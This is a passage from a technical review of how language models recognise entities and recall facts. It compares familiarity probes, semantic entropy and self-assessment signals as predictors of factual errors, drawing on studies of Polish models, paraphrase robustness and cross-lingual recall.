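| 7 billion | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous athletes from invented ones almost as well as the largest, but it never passes the strict test. It usually fails by identifying the person correctly but adding a false achievement, such as crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

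The signal also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.971 to 1.000, so it doesn't come only from odd spellings in the invented names. It separated obscure athletes from invented ones at 0.699 to 0.824, although both should be about equally unfamiliar to the models. Some of that second separation may be chance, since searching for the best layer can produce an AUROC of about 0.70 by itself, but in the larger models the signal seems to depend partly on the form of the name.

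The correctness figures need more caution. A model that answers correctly 85% of the time for every athlete would get all five answers right for only about 44% of athletes, so 19 of 42 is compatible with fairly good individual answers. The strict grader could also fail an answer for being cut off at the 64-token limit, and unreadable verdicts counted as failures. The lenient grading avoids some of these problems because it allows omissions and cut-off sentences, as long as the identity and sport are right and no major achievements are invented. It gives higher scores, which rise with model size in the same way.

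The test also lets the model choose what to write. A model that replies only that Lewandowski is a footballer can pass, while one that knows more about him can fail by adding a wrong detail. The scores therefore measure how reliably a model describes a familiar person rather than how many facts it knows about them.

If the signal reflected factual knowledge, it should also separate right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes. Brzezinka tested this with the lenient grades, requiring three, four or all five answers to be right. In the eight comparisons with enough cases on both sides, the better of the two concentration measures had an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.78, and searching over layers with so few names could produce much of that by chance. The trained probe's AUROC ranged from 0.584 to 0.929, with the highest figure coming from the largest model, which answered correctly for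 33 athletes and incorrectly for nine. Brzezinka treats that result as suggestive. A larger model may carry a usable signal of correctness, but there are too few data here to establish it.

The study has a single author, and each comparison involves at most 84 names. Manual checks of 615 lenient verdicts found only two odd ones, which supports the lenient grades more than the strict ones. The contrast between a flat familiarity signal and rising correctness is also partly due to the choice of names. Telling famous names from invented ones is so easy that even the smallest model scores near the maximum, so the test could not show any further growth in familiarity.

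### Familiarity and popularity in twelve models

Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), uses a harder test, with names at every level of popularity. It covers 1,200 real Polish subjects, divided into ten equal groups by visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish the three most popular groups from the invented names, and used its estimate of how likely a name is to be real as the familiarity score.

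The question is whether this score rises with popularity among the real names. Averaged over athletes, cities, writers and musicians, the rank correlations were:

| Model family | Number of models | Correlation of familiarity with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, developed for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, existing models trained further on Polish | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4, multilingual | 2 | 0.09 |
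| Qwen3, multilingual | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 |

All four model families separate real names from invented ones. But in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, a real name's familiarity score is almost unrelated to its popularity, and even in the Polish models the relation is only moderate. An earlier pilot found an average correlation of 0.75 across six models, but it used the famous and obscure names from the first study, which suggests that choosing extreme cases can raise the correlation substantially.

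Training on Polish text seems to explain the difference between the families better than size does. Qwen3's correlation hardly changed between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. In two of the models that the PLLuM developers started from, the correlation rose after further training on Polish, from 0.193 to 0.359 in one and from 0.102 to 0.277 in the other. Models in a family share data and methods, so Brzezinka cautions that the sample is closer to four independent cases than twelve. The result also depends on the method used to read the activations. For the smallest PLLuM model, the correlation was 0.294 with the probe but −0.002 with the concentration measures.

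Page views only roughly measure how much a model has read about a subject. They count Polish readers, while a multilingual model may have learned about Polish cities and musicians from texts in which other subjects are prominent. A low correlation with page views therefore doesn't prove that familiarity doesn't track exposure in those models. The wording of the question seems less likely to explain the low correlation, since a probe trained on Polish questions also worked well when only the words around the name were in English.

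The largest model in each family also answered questions about 240 of the real names, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded five answers for each name. The 11-billion-parameter Bielik was right in 6% of its answers about the least popular tenth of subjects and 68% about the most popular tenth. Qwen3 14B could separate real names from invented ones, but it was right in only 16% of its answers about the most popular tenth. For these Polish subjects, whether Qwen3 14B recognised a name barely predicted whether it would describe the subject correctly.

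A model used as a grader can mark refusals as correct answers. Gemma 4 was the only one of the four models that declined some questions, and Claude marked about 88% of its refusals as factually correct. Excluding refusals, none of Gemma's answers about the least popular tenth of subjects were right, compared with 25% for the most popular tenth. A second grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with Claude on about 90% of a sample of verdicts overall, but much less often on Gemma's answers, where it marked far fewer refusals as correct.

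Popularity could explain why familiarity and correctness rise together in Bielik, since training data usually contains more about popular subjects. Brzezinka found that familiarity still helped to predict errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B after controlling for page views and subject type. But the paper elsewhere leaves open whether popularity explains the link, so this result needs confirmation. The result also doesn't separate the facts a model knows about a subject from the ones it lacks.

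### Errors that draw on a real association

A model can recognise a subject and still give a wrong answer about it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain this by arguing that some wrong answers come from the same process as right ones. Texts often mention Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may learn to associate the two. It can use that association to complete a true sentence about him, but also to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu.

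Their example of a true sentence is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. This is the kind of error they describe, because Obama does have a connection to Chicago but the sentence states the wrong one.

Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into three stages. Early layers collect information about the subject at the tokens of its name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the requested attribute. Cheang and colleagues expected an answer based on an association to depend on this route even when the answer is wrong. They expected an answer that merely fits the question, such as a common first name for someone's unknown father, to depend on it much less.

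To test this, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If P is the set of probabilities before blocking and Q the set afterwards, the measure (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) is

JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy, the measure of spread that Brzezinka applied to neurons. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 90% and another 10%, and blocking reverses them. The average of the two sets is 50% each, with an entropy of 1, and each set by itself has an entropy of 0.469. The divergence is therefore 0.531.

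The researchers computed the average divergence over all correct answers and used it as a cut-off. A wrong answer above it is an "associated" error, and one below it is "unassociated". Their questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Each model completed 12,293 of these, always with its likeliest answer:

| Answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
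| Associated error | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated error | 7,381 | 7,655 |

This test classes about 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's as associated. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, which is the average for correct answers. Unless the correct answers have a very lopsided distribution, around half of them also fall below that average, so an error can count as unassociated even if it relies on the subject's name as much as many correct answers do. A lower cut-off would class more errors as associated, but there is no natural place to set it.

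The cut-off also affects how far the later comparisons count as independent evidence. Cheang and colleagues found that correct answers and associated errors both depend on a strong flow of information from the name, and they acknowledge that this is expected from how they sorted the answers. They consider other tests more independent, such as corrupting the hidden state at the name. But information from that hidden state reaches the answer through the attention they blocked when sorting, so an answer sensitive to one intervention should usually be sensitive to the other.

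In layer 25 of Llama, the hidden states at the end of the prompt had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another for unassociated errors, compared with 0.2 for correct answers and 0.2 for associated errors. According to the researchers, this is because a familiar name adds information specific to that person, which moves the states apart, while an unfamiliar name leaves them dominated by the wording that all the questions share. They also computed the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. Measured against correct answers, it was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors.

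If an operator used these hidden states as embeddings and measured distance from the centre of many such questions, questions about unknown people could well be nearer the centre than questions about known people, because their states cluster together. A distance test would then flag the questions about known people instead. Cheang and colleagues didn't measure this, but a similar effect might have contributed to the negative result for Mahalanobis distance on short answers in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues.

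### Which errors a detector can find

Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals as error detectors. For the three signals from inside the model, they trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind. The other two were the probability of the model's answer and the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. They tested each signal on 200 correct answers and 200 errors, and averaged the results over five random divisions of the data. For Llama, the AUROC figures were:

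| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every signal detects unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. For Mistral, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on unassociated errors to 0.63 on associated ones. When the researchers trained and tested detectors for Llama on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC was about 0.8, which doesn't show this difference.

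Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. To count as associated, an error must rely on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that measures this reliance can't be expected to flag it as an error. The method also probably selects confident errors, because blocking the subject can change the output more when the model gives one name a high probability than when it spreads probability over many names. Probability and popularity may therefore perform at chance partly because the selected errors resemble correct answers in these respects.

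The probes' weak results are harder to explain this way. A probe at the end of the prompt can use any information in the hidden state, including a sign of falsehood unrelated to reliance on the name. Yet even a probe trained specifically on associated errors reached only 0.69. That is above chance, so the hidden state contains some information about correctness, and a different kind of probe or more training examples might extract more of it. But a signal that mainly reflects recognition will miss most of what separates these errors from correct answers.

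The kind of error a model makes depends on how popular the subject is. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in Llama's questions into three levels by page views. The lowest and highest levels had these results:

| Popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

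Popularity is a useful guide to whether Llama will be right, since the error rate falls from 95% to 48% as popularity rises. Even so, nearly half of the model's answers about the parents, spouses and birthdays of prominent people are wrong. Most of those errors are still unassociated, so a detector has a good chance of finding them, but the associated ones are concentrated among the subjects that users probably ask about most.

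At a threshold of 0.5, the end-of-prompt probe found 87% of the unassociated errors, and the version trained on associated errors found 60% of those. If these rates hold at every level of popularity, then in 1,000 questions about the most popular people, the probes would miss about 45 of the 340 unassociated errors and 56 of the 140 associated ones. Associated errors would make up more than half of the missed errors, compared with about 3% for the least popular people. The probe for associated errors also wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, so for the most popular people it would catch 84 associated errors but also flag about 167 of the 520 correct answers.

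The Karpathy example looks like an associated error, since the model apparently connected a deep-learning researcher with a famous deep-learning paper. This is an interpretation, because Lindsey and colleagues did not run the blocking test. If it is correct, the problem extends from sentence completion to a chat model trained to decline questions it can't answer. Cheang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to decline worked much less well on associated errors than on unassociated ones.

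The size of the problem in current systems is unknown. Cheang and colleagues tested two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short completions, with one wording for each relation and no chance to decline or reason first. Much larger models have learned more of these facts and should make fewer errors about prominent people. They also recognise more names, so a larger share of their remaining errors could be associated errors. Measuring that share would require access to the models' attention and hidden states, which the companies that run most of the strongest models don't give outside researchers.

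## Why are unfamiliar wordings of known material often answered well?

False alarms occur because a question can be unfamiliar for reasons that don't make it hard for the model to answer.

A question may use new wording to ask for a fact the model has already learned. The training data states the capital of France many times, so a model asked "wots da capitl of frnce m8" only has to interpret the spelling.

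A model may also combine stored facts that no training text has combined. One example is the question "How old was Marie Curie when the Titanic sank?" Curie was born in November 1867 and the ship sank in April 1912, so she was 44. A model that has stored both dates can work this out, but it can fail at each step. If it recalls each date 95% of the time and subtracts correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it will be right about 86% of the time.

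Other questions need a procedure rather than a particular fact. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model may never have seen the sum 48,217 + 36,594. It can still get the answer, 84,811, by adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying 1 whenever a column totals 10 or more. A model can learn this procedure from other sums. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that the documents that influence a model's answer to a mathematical question often show the method but rarely contain the answer.

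An embedding can place a new wording of known material far from the training texts that support the answer, so it does not always reflect the similarity that matters. Combinations and procedures raise a different problem, because the support for an answer may not lie in similar texts.

### Why the embedding moves when the content doesn't

To answer a question, a model has to identify the subject and attribute it is about. A question about the capital of France produces different tokens in standard and text-message spelling, but as the layers combine those tokens, both versions can lead to hidden states that represent the same request. The rest of the computation can then run in much the same way. *PolyFact* (2026) cites research on the same process across languages. According to that research, a model that has the fact can still fail to map the prompt into a representation that languages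 share, or fail to turn the result into words of the right language.

The hidden states also have to keep information about style and language, because a suitable reply depends on it. For example, a question in French usually calls for an answer in French. An embedding built from these states therefore reflects both content and form, and a distance formula can't isolate the one that matters for the answer.

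The Mahalanobis formula can even exaggerate differences in style. Suppose one axis of the embedding represents topic and another represents style. The reference questions cover many topics, with a variance of 4, but are all plainly worded, with a variance of 0.04. A plainly worded question two units from the average topic scores 2²/4 = 1. A question on the average topic but written like a text message, one unit from the average style, scores 1²/0.04 = 25. Style gets this much weight only because the reference questions hardly vary in it.

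Length can have a similar effect if the embedding is a plain average over tokens. If a user writes 90 tokens about a holiday and then asks a 10-token question, the question contributes only a tenth of the average, but the model can still focus its attention on the question.

### Changing the language around a name

Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity signal persists when the language of the question changes. The experiment used four Bielik and two Gemma 4 models and the famous, obscure and invented Polish names from the first study. Brzezinka replaced the Polish question stem "Kim jest …?" with "Who is …?" and left the names unchanged. A probe trained on questions in one language then scored questions in the other.

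The probes kept 96 to 101% of their within-language AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones, and 92 to 100% for separating famous names from obscure ones. But they had seen the same names in training, in the other language. When Brzezinka tested them on unseen names, the figure was 98 to 100% for Bielik and 74 to 93% for Gemma 4. (The paper's discussion still describes this second test as something left to do, although an earlier section reports the results.)

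The percentages understate the losses, because even guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 within one language and keeps 74% of it, it falls to about 0.70 and loses more than half of its advantage over guessing.

In Bielik, then, the signal depends little on the language of the words around the name. The result is weaker for Gemma 4. For both families, the questions kept the same name, which carries most of the meaning, and used only one template per language. The experiment tested familiarity readouts, not answers, so it doesn't show that either family answers equally well in Polish and English.

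### Factual accuracy under paraphrase

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the answers themselves. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. The researchers then tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, so that random sampling could not explain any change in the answers. For GPT-4.1, the percentages of correct answers were:

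| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 |

Paraphrasing the SimpleQA questions barely changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy, but the model gave the right answer in every wording for only about 65% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The average barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The model's most common result across the paraphrases was no longer correct for 11.3% of the questions it had first got right, but was correct for 7.2% of those it had first failed. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats a right answer that disappears under paraphrase as a sign that the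 model may have learned the fact but can't express it consistently.

The last column probably exaggerates the instability. Human raters judged that 92 to 98% of the paraphrase pairs they checked had the same meaning. If each question has five paraphrases and 4% of paraphrases are faulty, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase, and even a model with perfect knowledge could fail those questions. Deterministic decoding can also turn a tiny change in probability into a different answer when two candidates are almost tied.

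When a model can no longer answer a question correctly after it is reworded, it doesn't always give a false answer either. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases. Its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%, and its correct answers also fell slightly.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that closely followed the text of Wikipedia with more natural rewordings, using 2,150 facts and 13 models. None of its 104 statistical tests found a significant effect of phrasing. This is compatible with Faghih and colleagues' results, because the tests compared overall distributions of performance, where gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out.

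Smaller models can lose more accuracy when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing ARC, a set of science questions, lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, among larger models, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently across paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, since a weak model can give the same wrong answer every time.

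These studies didn't select paraphrases by embedding distance. Their questions are mostly fluent English, and many embedding models would probably place them close to the originals. The results are good evidence that ordinary rewording reduces current models' accuracy only a little on average, but they don't show how accuracy changes as prompts get farther away.

### When unusual form does weaken the signal

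In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested much stranger wordings. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For the one model family with searchable training data, perplexity was closely related to how often the statements' word sequences appeared in that data. They then trained probes on the altered statements to separate true from false.

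On a set of simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as average perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each kind of alteration, so a probe's failure to adapt to odd text can't explain the decline. This result is the best evidence here that unfamiliar form can make stored knowledge harder to use.

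But typos may destroy information as well as make a statement unfamiliar. If a typo garbles the name or number that makes a statement false, nobody could classify it reliably. Separating true statements from false ones is also a different task from answering a question. The effect also varied widely, and Gemma 3 4B was almost unaffected.

Translation weakened the separation more than the other changes did, but it did not measurably raise perplexity. An operator flagging unfamiliar prompts by perplexity would therefore have missed one of the most harmful changes.

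### Facts learned in one direction

Some rewordings swap the part of a fact that is given with the part that must be recalled, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, and called this the reversal curse.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how left-to-right training contributes to it. These models calculate the probability of a text as

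p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Training on a sentence that mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk raises the probability of "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but doesn't directly raise the probability of "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in only one order leaves the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

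Real training data may state a fact in both orders, and *RECALL* (2025) found that repeated phrases can help a model get from later words back to earlier ones. So the gap between direct and reverse questions is much smaller in recent models than the simplified theory predicts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking before answering reduced this gap from about 9 percentage points to 2.

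In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The study concludes that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. The result doesn't quite show this, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can answer by checking the forward statement that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. Thinking may also help by producing candidates to check.

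Other evidence also points to separate storage. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training methods that reduce the reversal curse worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that answers the reverse question. Models trained this way seemed to store the two directions as distinct entries rather than as one shared fact.

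An embedding would probably place the two Oasis questions close together, because they share a topic and most of their important words. If the model recalls the fact only when asked the forward question, distance can't reveal that it will miss the reverse one.

### Facts learned in one language

Translating a question can affect recall more than paraphrasing it. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) has 384 questions about subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, each translated into the other 11 languages. For example, German speakers can easily find out that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but few texts in other languages mention it.

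When Gemini 2.0 Pro and GPT-4o, both now old models, answered a question correctly in its source language, they also answered it correctly in other languages 65.0% and 67.0% of the time, respectively. Gemini's rate was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but share an alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Telling the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its rate from 62.3% to 70.0%, so the model had stored some of the answers it missed but had trouble retrieving them.

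In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) got six models to recall more facts from other languages without giving them any new information. Reasoning in the question's language raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. When the models first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language, accuracy rose by 15 points, with about as much computation as reasoning in the question's language. The most successful strategy used more computation and raised accuracy by 21 points.

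Real training data makes it hard to know which languages a model learned a fact in. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch and adding 2,048 invented facts, each a chosen number of times in each language. They then fitted the equation

accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

Here N_A and N_B are the numbers of texts about a fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much a text in B helps the model answer in A, compared with a text in A. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for English and Arabic in a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, it takes about 111 texts in one language to match one in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

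To find the cause, the researchers made a second copy of English that was identical except that every token had a different number. Learning a fact in one copy did not help the model in the other. The estimated transfer ratio was −2.6%, which the researchers attribute to noise around zero. It rose to 82.7% when they forced matching tokens to share half of their embedding. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent knowledge from transferring, even when grammar and content are identical.

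They aren't the whole explanation for real languages. Replacing Arabic words with English ones during training raised the ratio only to 12.6%. These models were also small, so we can't infer from them how much the largest models transfer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar barrier when extending an English model to Persian, which has a different script. Very little knowledge carried over after the researchers removed every mention of the facts' subjects from the Persian data and used difficult wrong options.

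Paraphrasing a question usually lowers a model's accuracy less than translating it does, perhaps because two English wordings share many tokens, often including the subject's name, and so can lead to the same stored fact. A Japanese question about a German actor may share no tokens with the texts that mention him. The lack of shared tokens may also partly explain why accuracy fell when Yauney and colleagues translated forum posts out of English.

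### When a far wording means a failure of recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether a model has encoded a fact by giving it the passage that leads up to the fact on Wikipedia, and tests recall by asking questions without that passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when answering without thinking. A model can therefore have encoded a fact that it produces after familiar text but not from a question alone, although the passage may also give clues to the answer.

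Rare facts are especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. Unusual wordings may also be riskier for rare facts, though the study didn't test this.

When a prompt is far from the training data, a tester can check whether the model knows the fact by asking the same question in plain words, or in the language in which most texts state the fact. If the model reliably answers both the far and the plain version, distance was a misleading sign that it didn't know the fact. If it answers only the plain version, it has stored the fact but can't retrieve it from the far wording. Declining to answer the far version is then reasonable, because knowing a fact, as defined here, includes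 answering reworded questions. If the model fails on both, the wording isn't the main problem, and the model may lack the fact altogether. The far prompt is equally distant in all three cases, so its distance can't distinguish them.

Having the model reword the question is a less reliable remedy. Faghih and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA and reported more correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, while its wrong answers were almost unchanged at about 50%.

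## Which signals come closer to what the model knows?

Operators can predict errors using signals other than distance, so the value of distance depends on how much it improves those predictions. The few direct tests so far have had mixed results. Ren and colleagues found that adding output distance to perplexity improved predictions of summary quality. But in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, combining Mahalanobis distance with answer probability gave worse results on short factual answers than using probability alone.

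### Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the score is

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose we ask a model five times where a river rises. Three answers name one lake, and the other two name a second and a third. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 = 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so many questions get exactly the same score.

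A second language model usually does the grouping, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. "Lewandowski is a Polish striker" implies "Lewandowski is a footballer", but not the reverse, so these two correct answers can end up in separate groups and raise the entropy. Entropy can also be low when the model repeats an error. Gemma 2 9B names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 about 76% of the time, so in about a quarter of attempts all five samples will be "BMW", and the entropy will be 0 even though the answer is wrong.

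In the first Bielik study, Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with the familiarity signal, which measures how concentrated the model's activity is before it answers. For the athletes, the AUROC figures were:

| Model size (parameters) | Familiarity signal, famous against invented | Semantic entropy, famous against invented | Semantic entropy, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.778 | – |
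| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.759 | 0.776 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 0.711 | 0.829 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.832 | 0.872 |

Familiarity is clearly better than semantic entropy at separating famous names from invented ones, and it needs only one pass through the model, while semantic entropy needs five answers and a step to group them. Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is better at predicting whether an answer is correct, where the concentration measures fail.

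The figures don't establish that second conclusion, because the two tests used different athletes. The concentration measures had to separate right from wrong among the 42 famous athletes. The last column of the table covers all 126, including the obscure and invented ones. Under the strict grading, which these figures appear to use, the largest model was fully correct on 19 athletes. The other 107 count as wrong, and 84 of those are obscure or invented. A signal that ranked 97% of the pairs involving these 84 correctly, and ordered the famous athletes at random, would have an AUROC of

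(84/107) × 0.97 + (23/107) × 0.5 ≈ 0.87

In this model, the concentration measures separate famous athletes from the other two groups with a score of about 0.97, so they might have matched semantic entropy on the same test without detecting any errors about famous people.

### Familiarity against detectors that read the answer

The follow-up study is a fairer comparison because it tests every signal on the same names. Brzezinka compared the familiarity probe with semantic entropy and adapted versions of three detectors (MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore) that use the model's internal states as it writes an answer. The test used 240 real and 80 invented names that the probe had not seen in training.

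The probe recognised invented names better than all of them, by 0.14 to 0.30 in AUROC. Part of this advantage may come from the form of the names, since a classifier given only their letter sequences reached 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probe.

Semantic entropy was the steadiest signal for predicting which real names a model would mostly get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 in all four models. The probe reached 0.764 for Bielik, 0.914 for Qwen3 and 0.722 for PLLuM, but only 0.409 for Gemma 4. The Qwen3 figure rests on just seven names that the model mostly got right. No difference between the best and second-best signal was statistically clear.

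Brzezinka also measured how well each signal works for choosing which questions to answer, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, the researcher ranks the questions from safest to riskiest according to the signal, finds the error rate on the first question, the first two, and so on through the full set, and then averages these rates. A lower AURC is better. If a signal puts two right answers ahead of two wrong ones, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, and the AURC is 0.21. The reverse order gives 0.79. A random order gives, on average, the model's overall error rate.

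| Signal | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.353 | 0.967 | 0.841 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.383 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.405 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 |
| Overall error rate | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 |

Averaged over the four models, every detector that reads the answer beats the probe. But the difference comes mostly from Gemma 4, whose refusals the grader usually marked as correct. Since Gemma 4 tended to decline questions about unfamiliar names, unfamiliarity appeared to predict correct answers. Without Gemma 4, the averages are 0.817 for semantic entropy, 0.825 for the probe and 0.86 to 0.90 for the other three. The probe then does about as well as semantic entropy, and a system can use it to send a question to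 a search engine before the model writes anything. None of these signals makes the models reliable on obscure Polish subjects, as the error rates show.

Familiarity helped to predict errors in Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001) even when Brzezinka controlled for popularity. This suggests that a familiarity signal measures more than popularity, which an operator could look up. The p-values indicate that the improvement in prediction is unlikely to be luck, but they don't measure its size. The Qwen3 result is also less reliable because the model had few successes.

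The paper also states that the probe outperforms a popularity-only gate for Bielik, with AURCs of "0.662 vs. 0.606". Lower AURC is better, so these figures contradict that claim and favor popularity, unless the paper gives them in the wrong order. The probe's figure also differs from the 0.701 in the main comparison. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the case that familiarity improves on popularity rests on the two p-values. The test did not include embedding distance.

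### Asking the model whether it can answer

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can also largely predict whether they know the answer to a question, without considering a particular answer. Later researchers trained models to express such estimates. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) describes a method called Internal Confidence that avoids the extra training.

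The system shows the model a question and asks whether it can answer accurately, "Yes" or "No". It doesn't wait for a reply. Instead, it converts the hidden state at the last token into probabilities for the two words, and takes the probability of "Yes". It then repeats this calculation for earlier layers and the tokens just before the end, and combines the results:

IC = Σ w · P(Yes | h)

The sum is over the hidden states h. The weight w is largest for the last token and layer, and is proportional to exp(−α · j²) for a state j steps away. With α = 1, the last three layers have weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If their probabilities of "Yes" are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value for that token is 0.74.

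Chen and colleagues count a question as answerable if the model's single likeliest answer is correct. For Phi-3, the smallest of their three models, with 3.8 billion parameters, they compared the method with simpler signals, including the perplexity of the question itself, which reflects how familiar its wording is. The AUROC figures were:

| Signal | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|
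| Perplexity of the question | 0.618 | 0.577 |
| Probability of "Yes", last token and layer only | 0.649 | 0.613 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.647 | 0.607 |

The model's own estimate of whether it can answer is thus only slightly better as a signal than how familiar the wording is. Combining layers did not improve the AUROC, but it raised the prediction rejection ratio slightly, from 0.277 to 0.301 on TriviaQA. Phi-3 is a small model from 2024, and larger models may assess themselves better. But a model's answer to "Can you answer this?" can depend on whether it recognises the subject, which makes errors that draw on a real association hard to detect.

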